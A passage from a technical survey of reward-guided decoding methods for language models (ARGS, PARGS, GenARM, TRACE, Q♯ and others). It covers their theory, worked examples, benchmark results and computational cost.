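In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole reward and every other token contributes zero, so all unfinished candidates score zero. ARGS then multiplies each base probability by exp(w × 0) = 1, which leaves it unchanged. The reward model therefore influences only the final token.

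The zero case isn't the worst one, as the earlier example of a request for help shows. A value function gives "Sure" a score of 6 and "No" a score of 2. Suppose that three reward models score all four finished answers correctly but differ on these two openings. With w = 0.5 and sampling, the results are:

| Score for "Sure" | Score for "No" | Probability of "Sure" | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
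| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.12 | 4.9 |

The unsteered average is 4. All three models still improve on it because they choose the second token, which is the last, correctly, but a long answer has many more chances to go wrong before the end. The Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers is the same for all three.

The theorem does not apply to RAD, because RAD's loss covers every prefix, although Rashid and colleagues at one point mistakenly describe RAD, too, as learning only from finished texts.

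### Training on pairs of prefixes

Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss but apply it to prefixes as well. If answer A beat answer B, they assume that the first i tokens of A also beat the first i tokens of B, for every i. Prefixes therefore inherit the label of the full answer, as in FUDGE, but here the label is a preference between two answers. They call the method PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling). To save computation, they train on a random sample of prefix pairs, 1.5 to 2 times as many as there are answer pairs.

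Lemma 2 describes what the new score means, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model:

σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(the answer that begins with prefix 1 beats the one that begins with prefix 2)

The probability refers to the preference data. Suppose the base model in the example wrote both answers in every pair, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the listed rewards. Then answers that begin with "Sure" beat those that begin with "No" 81% of the time, so the two scores differ by log(0.81/0.19), or about 1.5.

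If the answers came from other writers, the score reflects how those writers tend to finish a given opening, the same mismatch that affected FUDGE's formality classifier. Rashid and colleagues see this as a benefit because the guide needs no new samples when the base model changes.

A single score per prefix also cannot always satisfy the lemma. Suppose one prefix leads to a superb answer half the time and a terrible one otherwise. It wins about half its comparisons with a prefix that always leads to a mediocre answer, and about half with one that always leads to a decent answer. By the lemma, all three prefixes should have equal scores, even though the decent answer usually beats the mediocre one.

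In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe another weakness. Suppose the best answer beats a rival, but the rival beats two poor answers that share the best answer's opening. That opening has won only one of three comparisons, so it scores lower than the rival's. The score depends on how often each opening appears in winning and losing answers, not on the best answer it could lead to.

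They make a similar objection to Controlled Decoding. An opening that leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6 has a value of 0, which is lower than the value of an opening that always leads to 4. Whether this ranking is a fault depends on how strongly the guide will steer the rest of the answer. The soft value of the first opening is 5.3 at η = 1, when later steering can nearly always avoid the bad ending, but 1.7 at η = 10.

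### The price: a ratio of two policies

Theorem 3 relates PARGS to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For each prefix length i, there is an optimal policy πᵢ, which makes every prefix of that length likely in proportion to base(prefix) × exp(β × r(prefix)). The next-token probabilities in PARGS are proportional to

πᵢ(prefix + x) / πᵢ₋₁(prefix)

The two terms in this ratio come from different policies, which generally disagree. If a single distribution over whole answers determined both terms, the ratio would be exactly that distribution's next-token probability. In the example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy for one token gives "Sure" a probability of 0.67, because the scores differ by only about 1.5. The optimal policy for two tokens, which covers finished answers, gives a probability of 0.88 to answers that begin with "Sure". PARGS uses the first probability, so it picks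 "Sure" too rarely.

Rashid and colleagues argue that no prefix length is inherently better than another, and that computing exact probabilities for whole answers would require a sum over exponentially many completions. They are right about the sum, but their claim about prefix length is harder to accept. People judge finished answers, so the policy for finished answers is the natural goal. A guide that learns soft values can approximate that policy without computing the sum.

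### Comparisons with ARGS, Controlled Decoding, DPO and PPO

The table gives results for summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large as the base model, and for following general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model, trained on finished answers, scored 100 outputs per method. The "PARGS preferred" columns show how often GPT-4 judged the PARGS output better, not counting ties.

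| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: PARGS preferred | Instructions: reward | Instructions: PARGS preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | not reported | −0.18 | 52% |
| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | 75% | −0.04 | 53% |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 73% | 0.01 | 42% |
| PARGS | 2.36 | – | 0.21 | – |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 55% | 1.15 | 29% |
| DPO | 0.81 | 59% | −0.57 | 65% |
| PPO | 2.41 | 56% | not tested | not tested |

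When GPT-4 compared PARGS with ARGS on instructions, PARGS won 42% of the comparisons, lost 35% and tied 23%. In twenty comparisons by human raters, PARGS won nine, lost one and tied ten.

Part of the gap in the summary test arises because PARGS samples its tokens, while ARGS picks them greedily. A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06, so the change in training data accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.8 difference.

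With Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF conversations, PARGS was not significantly better than ARGS (p = 0.46) or Controlled Decoding (p = 0.20). With GPT-4 as the judge, PARGS beat DPO in only 27% of comparisons and tied in 14%.

In the 2025 experiments by Rashid and colleagues, which used different base models, PARGS had a much smaller lead over ARGS on summaries. The average reward was 0.98 for the base model, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.56 for PARGS, 2.05 for PPO and 2.08 for DPO. On conversations, ARGS scored 1.41 and PARGS 1.63. The standard errors were 0.16 to 0.19, so there was no clear difference between the two methods in either test. ARGS did better than the base model in both, which would be unlikely if its prefix scores were purely arbitrary.

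### How badly real reward models score prefixes

Theorem 1 describes what the loss permits. But a real network uses the same weights at every position, so some of what it learns about finished answers may carry over to unfinished ones.

Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of summaries. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the reward model agreed with them 80% of the time for complete summaries. For summaries cut off at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, it agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Each percentage is based on at most ten pairs, though.

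Nikulkov's larger test gives a similar result. Seven ordinary reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, picked the preferred answer 84% to 94% of the time when given both answers in full, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given just the first half of each.

The first halves did contain useful information. Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One trains each prefix's score to match the model's own score for the finished answer, and the other trains it to match the model's score for the prefix one token longer. CD-FUDGE and temporal-difference learning use the same kinds of target, respectively. For the largest model, accuracy on first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss on full answers. For the smallest, it rose from 48.0% to 63.5%.

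*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that these tests combine: judging an unfinished answer as it stands, and forecasting which answer will win once finished. On HH-RLHF, reward models for finished answers scored the eventual winner's prefix higher 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. They agreed more than 65% of the time with other language models' judgements of which prefix was better. The reward models can therefore judge a prefix as it stands to some extent, but they are poor at forecasting the winner.

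Their results also cast doubt on label inheritance as a remedy. When they trained a reward model on prefixes with inherited labels alone, ARGS got worse. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the share of ARGS answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell from 56% to 46%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 53% to 48%. One answer about scrambled eggs ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." Xie and colleagues then kept only the prefix pairs where a larger reward model agreed with the inherited label, which raised the figures to 57% and 55%. The drop with inherited labels alone contradicts the gains that Rashid and colleagues report. The two groups used different models, so the cause is unclear.

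Other papers report that the score of a partial answer predicts the final score fairly well. Quamar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the score after the first block of tokens and the final score, rising to 0.97 by the third block. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the final score, although some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) finds that the relationship strengthens as the prefix grows, and *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) finds a positive correlation even among answers to the same prompt. But *TreeBoN* (2024) calls partial scores "chaotic and not accurate" because they fluctuate from sentence to sentence.

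A reward model's scores for partial and full answers can correlate highly even if the model is poor at guiding token choices. A prefix that makes up most of an answer will score much like the whole, and when a study pools many prompts, difficult prompts can lower both scores together. ARGS has a harder task because it must choose between candidates that differ by one token, often near the start of the answer.

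Comparing longer pieces of text makes the reward model's task easier. In Xie and colleagues' tests with unmodified reward models, a search over chunks of several tokens matched or beat the two base models 68% and 66% of the time, compared with 56% and 53% for ARGS. On grade-school math problems, ARGS reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% to 45.5%, while the chunk-level search raised it to 57.5%.

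## GenARM and TRACE: making the guide cheap to run

ARGS, PARGS and Value Augmented Sampling run the guide once for every candidate token, so considering k candidates takes k runs for each token of the answer. GeDi, an earlier method, needs only two runs per token to control attributes, and several later methods achieve a similar reduction for rewards.

### Counting the guide's work

The last two columns give the total computation for a 500-token answer with k = 10, as a multiple of unsteered generation, assuming that both models store their results for earlier tokens and process only new ones. For blockwise selection, we assume the program chooses among ten blocks of 25 tokens, 20 times in a row.

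| Method | Tokens the base model processes | Tokens the guide processes | Total, guide as large as the base model | Total, guide a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guide run on 10 candidates | 500 | 5,000 | 11 | 2 |
| GeDi or DExperts | 500 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Guide that scores the whole vocabulary at once | 500 | 500 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Blockwise selection | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 11 |

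Blockwise selection calls the guide only 200 times, but each call processes 25 tokens, and the base model has to generate ten times as much text. A small guide therefore saves much less with blockwise selection than with per-token steering.

Scoring ten candidates takes more computation than scoring one, but often little more time, because a graphics processor with spare capacity can score them in parallel.

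### GenARM: a reward made of token log-probabilities

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary language model as the reward model. It reads the prefix once and gives a probability π to every possible next token. The reward of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

r(answer) = log π(token 1 | prompt) + log π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The guide is trained on ordinary pairs of whole answers, one preferred and one rejected, so nobody has to label prefixes. It learns to make the preferred answers more probable than the rejected ones. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference between the two rewards multiplied by a constant. DPO's loss has the same form, but it first divides each answer's probability by the probability that the original model gave it.

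During generation, the program adds the guide's log-probabilities, multiplied by 1/β, to those of the base model:

new P(x | prefix) ∝ base(x | prefix) × π(x | prefix)^(1/β)

Suppose the text so far is advice on dealing with people who disagree with you. The base model gives "respect", "ignore" and "avoid" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the guide gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. At β = 1 the new probabilities are 0.62, 0.17 and 0.21.

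DExperts uses nearly the same rule but also subtracts the logits of an anti-expert. Its expert had little effect alone because it had only learned to imitate non-toxic text. GenARM's guide also learns from rejected answers, so GenARM doesn't need a second guide at generation time.

However, an untrained guide of this kind still changes the base model's output. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues started the guide as a copy of the base model and used β = 1. Before training, this setup squares the base model's probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Some of GenARM's effect may come from this sharpening and not from the preferences. Comparing GenARM with the base model at a lower temperature would help separate the two.

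### What a sum of log-probabilities can represent

A log-probability can never be above zero, and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. These constraints don't limit which preferences the reward model can express, because subtracting the same constant from the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward becomes a log-probability if that constant is the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible answers.

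In the earlier example of a request for help, the four answers had rewards of 8, 0, 5 and 0. Subtracting the constant, 8.05, from each reward gives log-probabilities of −0.05, −8.05, −3.05 and −8.05. A guide of this form can therefore express the same preferences, and the same target distribution over whole answers, as any other reward model.

In theory, this form also fixes the flaw that Rashid and colleagues found in ARGS, whose training does not determine the scores of prefixes. The guide's probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so the probabilities of all whole answers determine those of all prefixes. In the example, "Sure" must get 0.95 and "No" 0.05.

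But these numbers are only approximately right for choosing the next token. The exact guide weights each completion by its probability under the base model, whereas GenARM's guide adds up exp(reward) over all completions and counts each one equally. At a guidance strength of 0.5, GenARM's rule picks "Sure" with a probability of 0.82, while the exact target gives it 0.88. The error could be larger with a real vocabulary, because most possible completions of a prefix are gibberish that the base model would almost never write. No person has compared these completions, so their influence depends on how the guide generalises.

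Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, make two other objections to rewards of this kind. The first is that training depends only on the total reward for an answer, so the guide may reward neutral words such as "and" or "the" and weaken the signal from the words that mattered. The second is that the guided model comes to imitate the small guide, which limits it to the guide's abilities. This is clearly true at very high guidance strengths, where the base model's probabilities have little effect. At moderate strengths the base model still has a large effect, and GenARM's results with larger models suggest that any such limit is not strict.

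### How well GenARM steers

Xu and colleagues first tested GenARM on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, using a base model and a guide with 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-4 judged the responses. GenARM beat ARGS in 65% of comparisons and lost in 26%. Against DPO, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%, whereas ARGS won only 24% of its comparisons with DPO.

GenARM won 66% of its comparisons with Transfer-Q, which continues each of ten candidate tokens for another 20 tokens before scoring it. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 131 seconds and ARGS took 7.7. GenARM's advantage over ARGS was therefore almost entirely in quality.

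To test small guides on larger models, GenARM trained a guide with 7 billion parameters and used it on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models. The score was how often a judge preferred a model's answers to 805 general instructions over those of the unsteered 7B model. GenARM improved all three models and did better than best-of-16 with each. It beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B it achieved over 70% of DPO's improvement without training the 70B model. ARGS often produced gibberish in longer answers.

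The guide fell further behind DPO as the base model grew, but DPO had an advantage at the larger sizes because it trained each model separately. Several guides can also steer a model together, and *UniARM* (2026) builds a single guide for several goals.

### Reward models that score every token at once

GenARM's guide gets its speed from the output layer of a language model, which produces a number for each token in the vocabulary. Troshin and colleagues use the same layer to predict a label, such as a comment's toxicity rating. Their guide, ARM, computes

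score(x) = score of the prefix + adjustment for x

The adjustment depends on the guide's internal vector for the prefix and a stored vector for x. Training pushes the adjustments for randomly chosen tokens towards zero to keep the scores of rare or irrelevant tokens from varying wildly. Without this step, the steered text had a higher perplexity.

Troshin and colleagues trained one version of their guide on labelled comments and another to copy the scores of RAD, the slower guide that runs once per candidate. Both were the size of GPT-2 Small and steered GPT-2 Large. The table gives results at k = 20 and two guidance strengths.

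| Guide | Average highest toxicity, β = 100 | Perplexity, β = 100 | Average highest toxicity, β = 300 | Perplexity, β = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 0.149 | 12.6 | 0.099 | 19.1 |
| ARM, copying RAD | 0.160 | 12.7 | 0.097 | 24.5 |
| ARM, trained on labels | 0.143 | 14.8 | 0.102 | 45.8 |

The copy was nearly as good as RAD at moderate strength, but strong steering made its text less predictable. In a test on turning negative openings positive, the copy did better. With k = 40 and a strength of 60, both succeeded about 61% of the time, but the copy's perplexity was 28 and RAD's was 42.

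These results qualify an earlier finding by Han and colleagues, whose guides did worse when they scored the whole vocabulary at once. A fast guide can apparently learn much of what a slow one has learned. RAD scores k candidates, either 20 or 40, which takes k times the compute of scoring one, while ARM's compute barely depends on k.

Rashid and colleagues built FaRMA, a one-pass guide for human preferences that changes what a prefix's score means. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on whole answers and a loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score one token later. If the two scores match for every prefix, a prefix's score is the reward of the best answer it could lead to. In the request-for-help example, "Sure" gets 8 and "No" gets 5. The second loss needs the maximum over the whole vocabulary, which would be far too slow to compute with one run per token.

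Scoring an opening by its best possible completion fixes the weakness they criticised in Controlled Decoding, which can rank a promising opening low because the base model usually finishes it badly. But it can also rank an opening too high, because the steered model may almost never write that best completion, and because the maximum of tens of thousands of predictions tends to be an overestimate.

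On Reddit summaries, with a base model and guide of 1 billion parameters each, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.46 for ARGS and 2.08 for DPO. Writing 100 summaries took 5 minutes with FaRMA, 32 with ARGS and 2 without steering. The two models together ran about 107 times per summary with FaRMA and 657 times with ARGS. On 50 conversations, FaRMA scored 1.80 and ARGS 1.41, with standard errors of 0.18, so the difference in quality is uncertain. With a guide half the size of the base model, the score was 1.41, compared with 1.18 without steering.

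ARGS was thus more than six times slower than the one-pass guide in these tests, but only 6% slower in Xu and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that one program scored its ten candidates in parallel and the other did not. One-pass scoring always saves computation, but the time saved depends on the program and on how busy the processor already is.

### TRACE: calculating the future instead of learning it

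All these guides learn to forecast from examples. TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, uses a calculation instead. Adding up every possible continuation is infeasible with a real language model, so TRACE does it with a much simpler model trained to imitate the base model.

That simpler model is a *hidden Markov model*. At each position, it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states (4,096 in TRACE). The state determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. Once the state is known, earlier tokens don't affect what follows, so a program can group all continuations by state.

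The attribute classifier must be simple too. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text has the attribute is the product of its tokens' weights. For non-toxicity, insults have low weights and most other words have weights near 1.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the text. Let B(z, m) be the average product of the weights of the next m tokens, given that the present state is z. With no tokens left, B(z, 0) = 1. For longer continuations,

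B(z, m) = sum over next states z′ of P(z′ | z) × (average token weight in z′) × B(z′, m − 1)

Take two states, calm and angry, with average token weights of 1 and 0.5. A calm state leads to another calm one with probability 0.9, and an angry state leads to another angry one with probability 0.7. With one token left,

- B(calm, 1) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- B(angry, 1) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

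With two tokens left, the same step gives 0.89 and 0.51. These values don't depend on the prompt, so the program needs to compute them only once for each attribute and text length.

During generation, a second, forward recursion updates the probability of each state after every token. To score a candidate, the program averages B over the states, weighting each state by its probability after that candidate, then multiplies by the weights of the tokens so far. With two tokens to go, a harmless word that leaves an 80% chance of the calm state scores 0.81, and one that leaves a 20% chance scores 0.59. TRACE multiplies the base model's probabilities by these scores, as in Bayes' theorem.

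The forecast is exact for the hidden Markov model, but that model is only a rough approximation of the base model. TRACE trains it on samples from the base model, which avoids the mismatch with human-written text that affected FUDGE's formality classifier. For GPT-2 Large, Weng and colleagues generated 10 million samples in about 18 hours and trained the hidden Markov model in another 2, on a single graphics processor. Adding a new attribute then takes about 10 seconds, because only the token weights change. Steering makes generation take about 10% longer.

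### TRACE's detoxification results

Weng and colleagues fitted the weights to Perspective API's scores for GPT-2's continuations. They first exaggerated the scores, so that a 40% chance of being non-toxic became 26% and a 20% chance became almost zero. The guide is therefore stricter than Bayes' theorem requires. TRACE can also exaggerate its forecasts in a similar way during generation. The table shows the methods that Weng and colleagues ran themselves on 10,000 prompts.

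| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.78 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.85 |
| TRACE, stricter during generation | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

TRACE matched DPO on toxicity and kept the text as varied as GPT-2's. On Gemma 2B, a newer model, it reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23% to 2%, compared with 6% for DPO. A hidden Markov model trained on a tenth of the samples did nearly as well, at 3%.

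The TRACE paper also reports a large lead over older guides, but most of this comparison is unreliable. It uses DExperts' 2021 score, from when Perspective API rated GPT-2's text as much more toxic than it did in TRACE's test. In Deng and Raffel's 2023 rescoring, where GPT-2 scored almost the same as in TRACE's test, DExperts scored 0.201, only slightly worse than TRACE's 0.187.

Perspective API also supplied both the training and evaluation scores, which favours TRACE over methods trained on other labels. The change on Gemma was smaller with GPT-4o mini as an independent judge. On a five-point scale for non-toxicity, the base model scored 4.39, DPO 4.65 and TRACE 4.69.

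One weight per token is a crude way to recognise toxicity. Weng and colleagues found that such a classifier fitted Perspective's scores far worse than a neural network did, with a cross-entropy of 0.386 compared with the network's 0.007. The classifier cannot distinguish an insult from a sentence that quotes the insult to condemn it. If a word for a minority often appears in toxic text, TRACE will also avoid it in harmless sentences. TRACE's good results suggest that a reliable forecast can make up for a weak classifier when the attribute depends mostly on word choice. Its experiments don't cover attributes such as truthfulness or logical consistency, which don't depend mostly on word choice.

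Simple weights make it easy to combine attributes, because the program can just multiply the weights together. When TRACE steered toward text that was both political and non-toxic, the average score for political content rose from 0.17 to 0.34, and toxicity stayed as low as with the non-toxicity guide alone.

### Steering only some of the tokens

Hu and colleagues' Sparse Inference-time Alignment, described earlier, also saves computation by steering only the tokens where the base model is uncertain. If it steers 20% of a 500-token answer with k = 10, the guide scores 1,000 candidates instead of 5,000. The guide still has to process the skipped tokens, but it can do so in parallel.

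Hu and colleagues compared uncertainty with other ways to choose which tokens to steer. Choosing at random did consistently worse. Steering only the beginning of the answer worked fairly well for harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens were mostly early ones, but less well for general instructions. The same uncertainty threshold was close to the best for every goal, although it selected more tokens for harmful requests.

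Steering about 20% of the tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8, with roughly a quarter of the computation by the paper's estimate. This best-of-8 was a weaker baseline than usual because it chose among its samples using the same guide rather than the full reward model. Matching blockwise search with eight candidates required steering 20% to 40% of the tokens.

Sparse steering can also improve the candidates for best-of-K, so fewer are needed. At equal quality, this combination cut the sampling time for 100 prompts from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds with Qwen3-4B.

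How much sparse steering improves quality over steering every token depends on which model scores the answers. For Qwen3-1.7B's answers to general instructions, a reward model gave average scores of 2.55 without steering, 4.16 with full steering and 6.20 with sparse steering. The corresponding ratings from GPT-4o, out of 10, were 6.66, 6.89 and 6.97. For harmful requests, GPT-4o's ratings rose from 3.27 without steering to 8.11 with full steering and 8.17 with sparse steering. The main reason to skip tokens is therefore that it takes less computation.

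### Reusing guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order, often several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) speeds up a form of steering that uses a reward model's gradients instead of a prefix classifier. The program provisionally fills all the blanks, scores the result and computes how a change at each position would affect the reward. Normally it repeats this compute-intensive step for every token.

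FastGuide computes the guidance once for a group of up to eight positions, but it updates the diffusion model's own probabilities after each token because words chosen independently may not fit together. Steering raised the share of prompts with at least one clashing pair from 58% to 90%. If the prediction for a position is still too uncertain after the update, FastGuide leaves that position blank until the next round.

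On three sets of prompts and two diffusion models, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than computing guidance for every token, and its rewards were at most 0.75 points lower. In one test, the time per 128-token answer fell from 37.3 to 9.6 seconds, and the reward fell from 2.53 to 2.08. Also reusing the model's own probabilities saved no more time and reduced the reward to 0.38. Best-of-4 without guidance took 10.8 seconds and scored 1.52.

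### Token probabilities, vocabulary and memory

Per-token steering requires the base model's next-token probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model has all of them, but commercial interfaces may return only the most likely few, or none. In the experiments described earlier, OpenAI's interface returned 100 per step for GPT-3 Ada and five for GPT-3.5. With five, even a guide that scores the whole vocabulary can only reorder those five tokens. Blockwise selection avoids this problem because it needs only the model's text output.

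GenARM, ARM and FaRMA combine the guide's score for each token with the base model's score for the same token, so, like GeDi and DExperts, they need a guide that shares the base model's vocabulary. TRACE's hidden Markov model always shares it because it is trained on the base model's tokens. A guide that reads whole blocks can use a different vocabulary, since it can convert each block to text and split that text into its own tokens.

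The guide also has to stay in memory during generation. Hu and colleagues tested guides as large as the base model, which raised memory use from 4.2 to 8.9 gigabytes for Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes for Qwen3-4B. Adding a 7-billion-parameter guide to a 70-billion-parameter model increases the total number of parameters by only a tenth. TRACE's hidden Markov model for GPT-2 Large has about 220 million parameters, over a quarter as many as GPT-2 Large, and nearly all of them store the token probabilities for each hidden state.

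## Q♯: retraining the guide on text it has steered

Almost all the guides described so far learn offline, from texts that exist before steering begins. Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp"), which Zhou and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, alternates between steering and retraining. They designed it to correct two faults they see in Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling. Both methods train the guide to predict the average reward of the base model's completions, which does not give the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They also train it on a fixed dataset, which may contain few of the prefixes that the steered model writes.

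### Deriving the soft value

The goal is to maximize the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence from the base model, measured over whole answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that this divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token if later tokens count as much as earlier ones. We can therefore find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the answer.

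Just before the last token, every candidate x leads to a known reward r(x). The best probabilities are proportional to base(x | prefix) × exp(r(x)/η), and with them the objective reaches

V(prefix) = η × log [average of exp(r(x)/η) over the base model's next tokens]

One token earlier, V takes the place of the reward:

V(prefix) = η × log [average of exp(V(prefix + x)/η) over the base model's next tokens]

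When we insert the first formula into the second, the exponential cancels the logarithm. What remains is an average of averages, which is simply an average over the last two tokens. Repeating the step back to any earlier prefix gives the soft value:

soft value(prefix) = η × log [average of exp(final reward/η) over the base model's completions]

The cancellation works because a prefix and a token fully determine the next prefix. The formula would not hold in a game with dice, where chance also affects which state follows a move.

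The derivation shows that the soft value is the best result steering can still achieve from a prefix, counting both future reward and future KL divergence. The average reward is what the base model would achieve from that prefix without further steering.

### Two branches with different rewards

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets 0. The values in the table are for a base model that picks each branch half the time.

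| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Soft value at η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Probability when steering by average reward | 62% | 38% |
| Probability when steering by soft value | 0.2% | 99.8% |

On the right branch, the steered model picks the reward of 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Raising that probability from 5% adds a KL divergence of about 3, which at η = 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.3, to 0.7. The average reward doesn't account for this later steering. Both guides lead to the same choice on the right branch, but a model guided by average rewards reaches that branch too rarely. Its expected reward is 0.44, compared with 0.997 for a model guided by the soft value.

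The soft value and the average reward differ less when steering is weak. At η = 10, the right branch has a soft value of 0.052, close to its average reward. When η is above about 0.73, the left branch has the higher soft value as well as the higher average reward, because reaching the reward of 1 would require too large a departure from the base model.

As η approaches zero, the guide that uses average rewards always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft value always leads to the reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues also compare the KL divergences in this limit, but their figure for the soft value counts only the choice of branch and omits the later choice between 1 and 0, which adds log 20, or about 3. If the base model gives both branches equal probability, the totals are 3.7 for the soft value and 0.69 for the average reward, so Q♯ moves further from the base model in this case. At the same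 KL divergence of 0.69, however, steering by soft value with a larger η would earn about 0.40 rather than 0.1.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics, an answer is usually either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). If the base model would finish correctly with probability p after a certain token, the two rules multiply that token's probability by

average reward: exp(p/η)

soft value: 1 − p + p × exp(1/η)

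At η = 0.1, the second factor is 1 + 22,025p, which is nearly proportional to p unless p is tiny. The table shows how much each rule favors a token with a higher chance of success over one with a lower chance.

| Higher chance | Lower chance | Factor, average reward | Factor, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55 | 1.8 |

When rewards are right-or-wrong and guidance is strong, Q♯ steers almost as FUDGE would with the same guide, because FUDGE multiplies by p. Steering by average reward is too weak when success is rare and too strong when it is common. Halving η to 0.05 would raise the average-reward factor from 55 to about 3,000 but leave the soft value's factor at 1.8.

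### Controlled Decoding's own objective

Mudgal and colleagues did not claim to solve this problem. They call their token-by-token objective "more restrictive" than the one for whole answers. They also point out that they measured KL divergence over whole answers, which favors PPO, DPO and IPO because those methods directly optimise the trade-off between reward and that divergence.

The criticism applies more fully to Han and colleagues. They state the problem for whole answers and then present reweighting by average reward as its solution, but the tree is a counterexample to that claim.

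Einbinder and colleagues separate the two problems in their 2026 paper. The per-token version requires the average reward after the next token to reach a threshold c at every step, assuming the base model writes the rest. They prove that any policy that meets this condition also reaches an expected reward of c over whole answers. But the condition can rule out good policies. With c = 0.5, no policy satisfies it at the first step of the tree, where the averages are 0.1 and 0.05, even though always going right and then choosing the reward of 1 would earn 1. Their own method also relies on average rewards, so guides of this kind remain in use.

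### Prefixes that the base model rarely writes

The second fault would remain even if the guide learned the right quantity. Offline training does not correct the guide's errors on steered text, because the training data does not include the prefixes that steering produces.

Researchers in imitation learning know this problem well. A program that learns to drive from recordings of an expert driver sees few examples of a car close to the edge of the road, so it has little guidance once it drifts there. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, the program drives, the expert says what to do in the situations that come up, and the program trains again on the old and new examples together.

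*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured the same kind of mismatch in language models that fix software. Two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had trained to imitate attempts by an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each student then made 50 attempts at each of ten problems, and an embedding model turned the history at every turn into a vector. The distance between the students' vectors and the expert's grew as the attempts went on. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the 2011 idea to such agents, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In each round, student and teacher together produce new attempts, and the student trains on the teacher's labels for them.

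Q♯ adapts DAgger to guides. The base model takes the place of the expert, but it supplies completions instead of advice.

### The training loop

Each round of Q♯ has four steps:

1. The base model, steered by the current guide, writes an answer up to a random point.
2. The base model finishes the answer without steering.
3. A program checks the finished answer and records its reward.
4. The new examples join those from earlier rounds, and a new guide trains on the whole pool.

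In the first round there is no guide yet, so the base model writes everything.

The second step keeps the training target fixed. The soft value depends on how the base model completes a prefix, so an unsteered completion is a valid example no matter how the prefix was generated. In the tree, 5% of completions of the right branch earn a reward of 1 in every round. If the steered model finished the answers, that share would rise to over 99.9% as the guide improved. Old and new examples would then come from different models, and the guide would count the effect of later steering twice.

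The base model writes every token after the switch, so every prefix of the answer from the switch onward can serve as a training example with the same final reward. Earlier prefixes cannot, because the steered model wrote part of what follows them.

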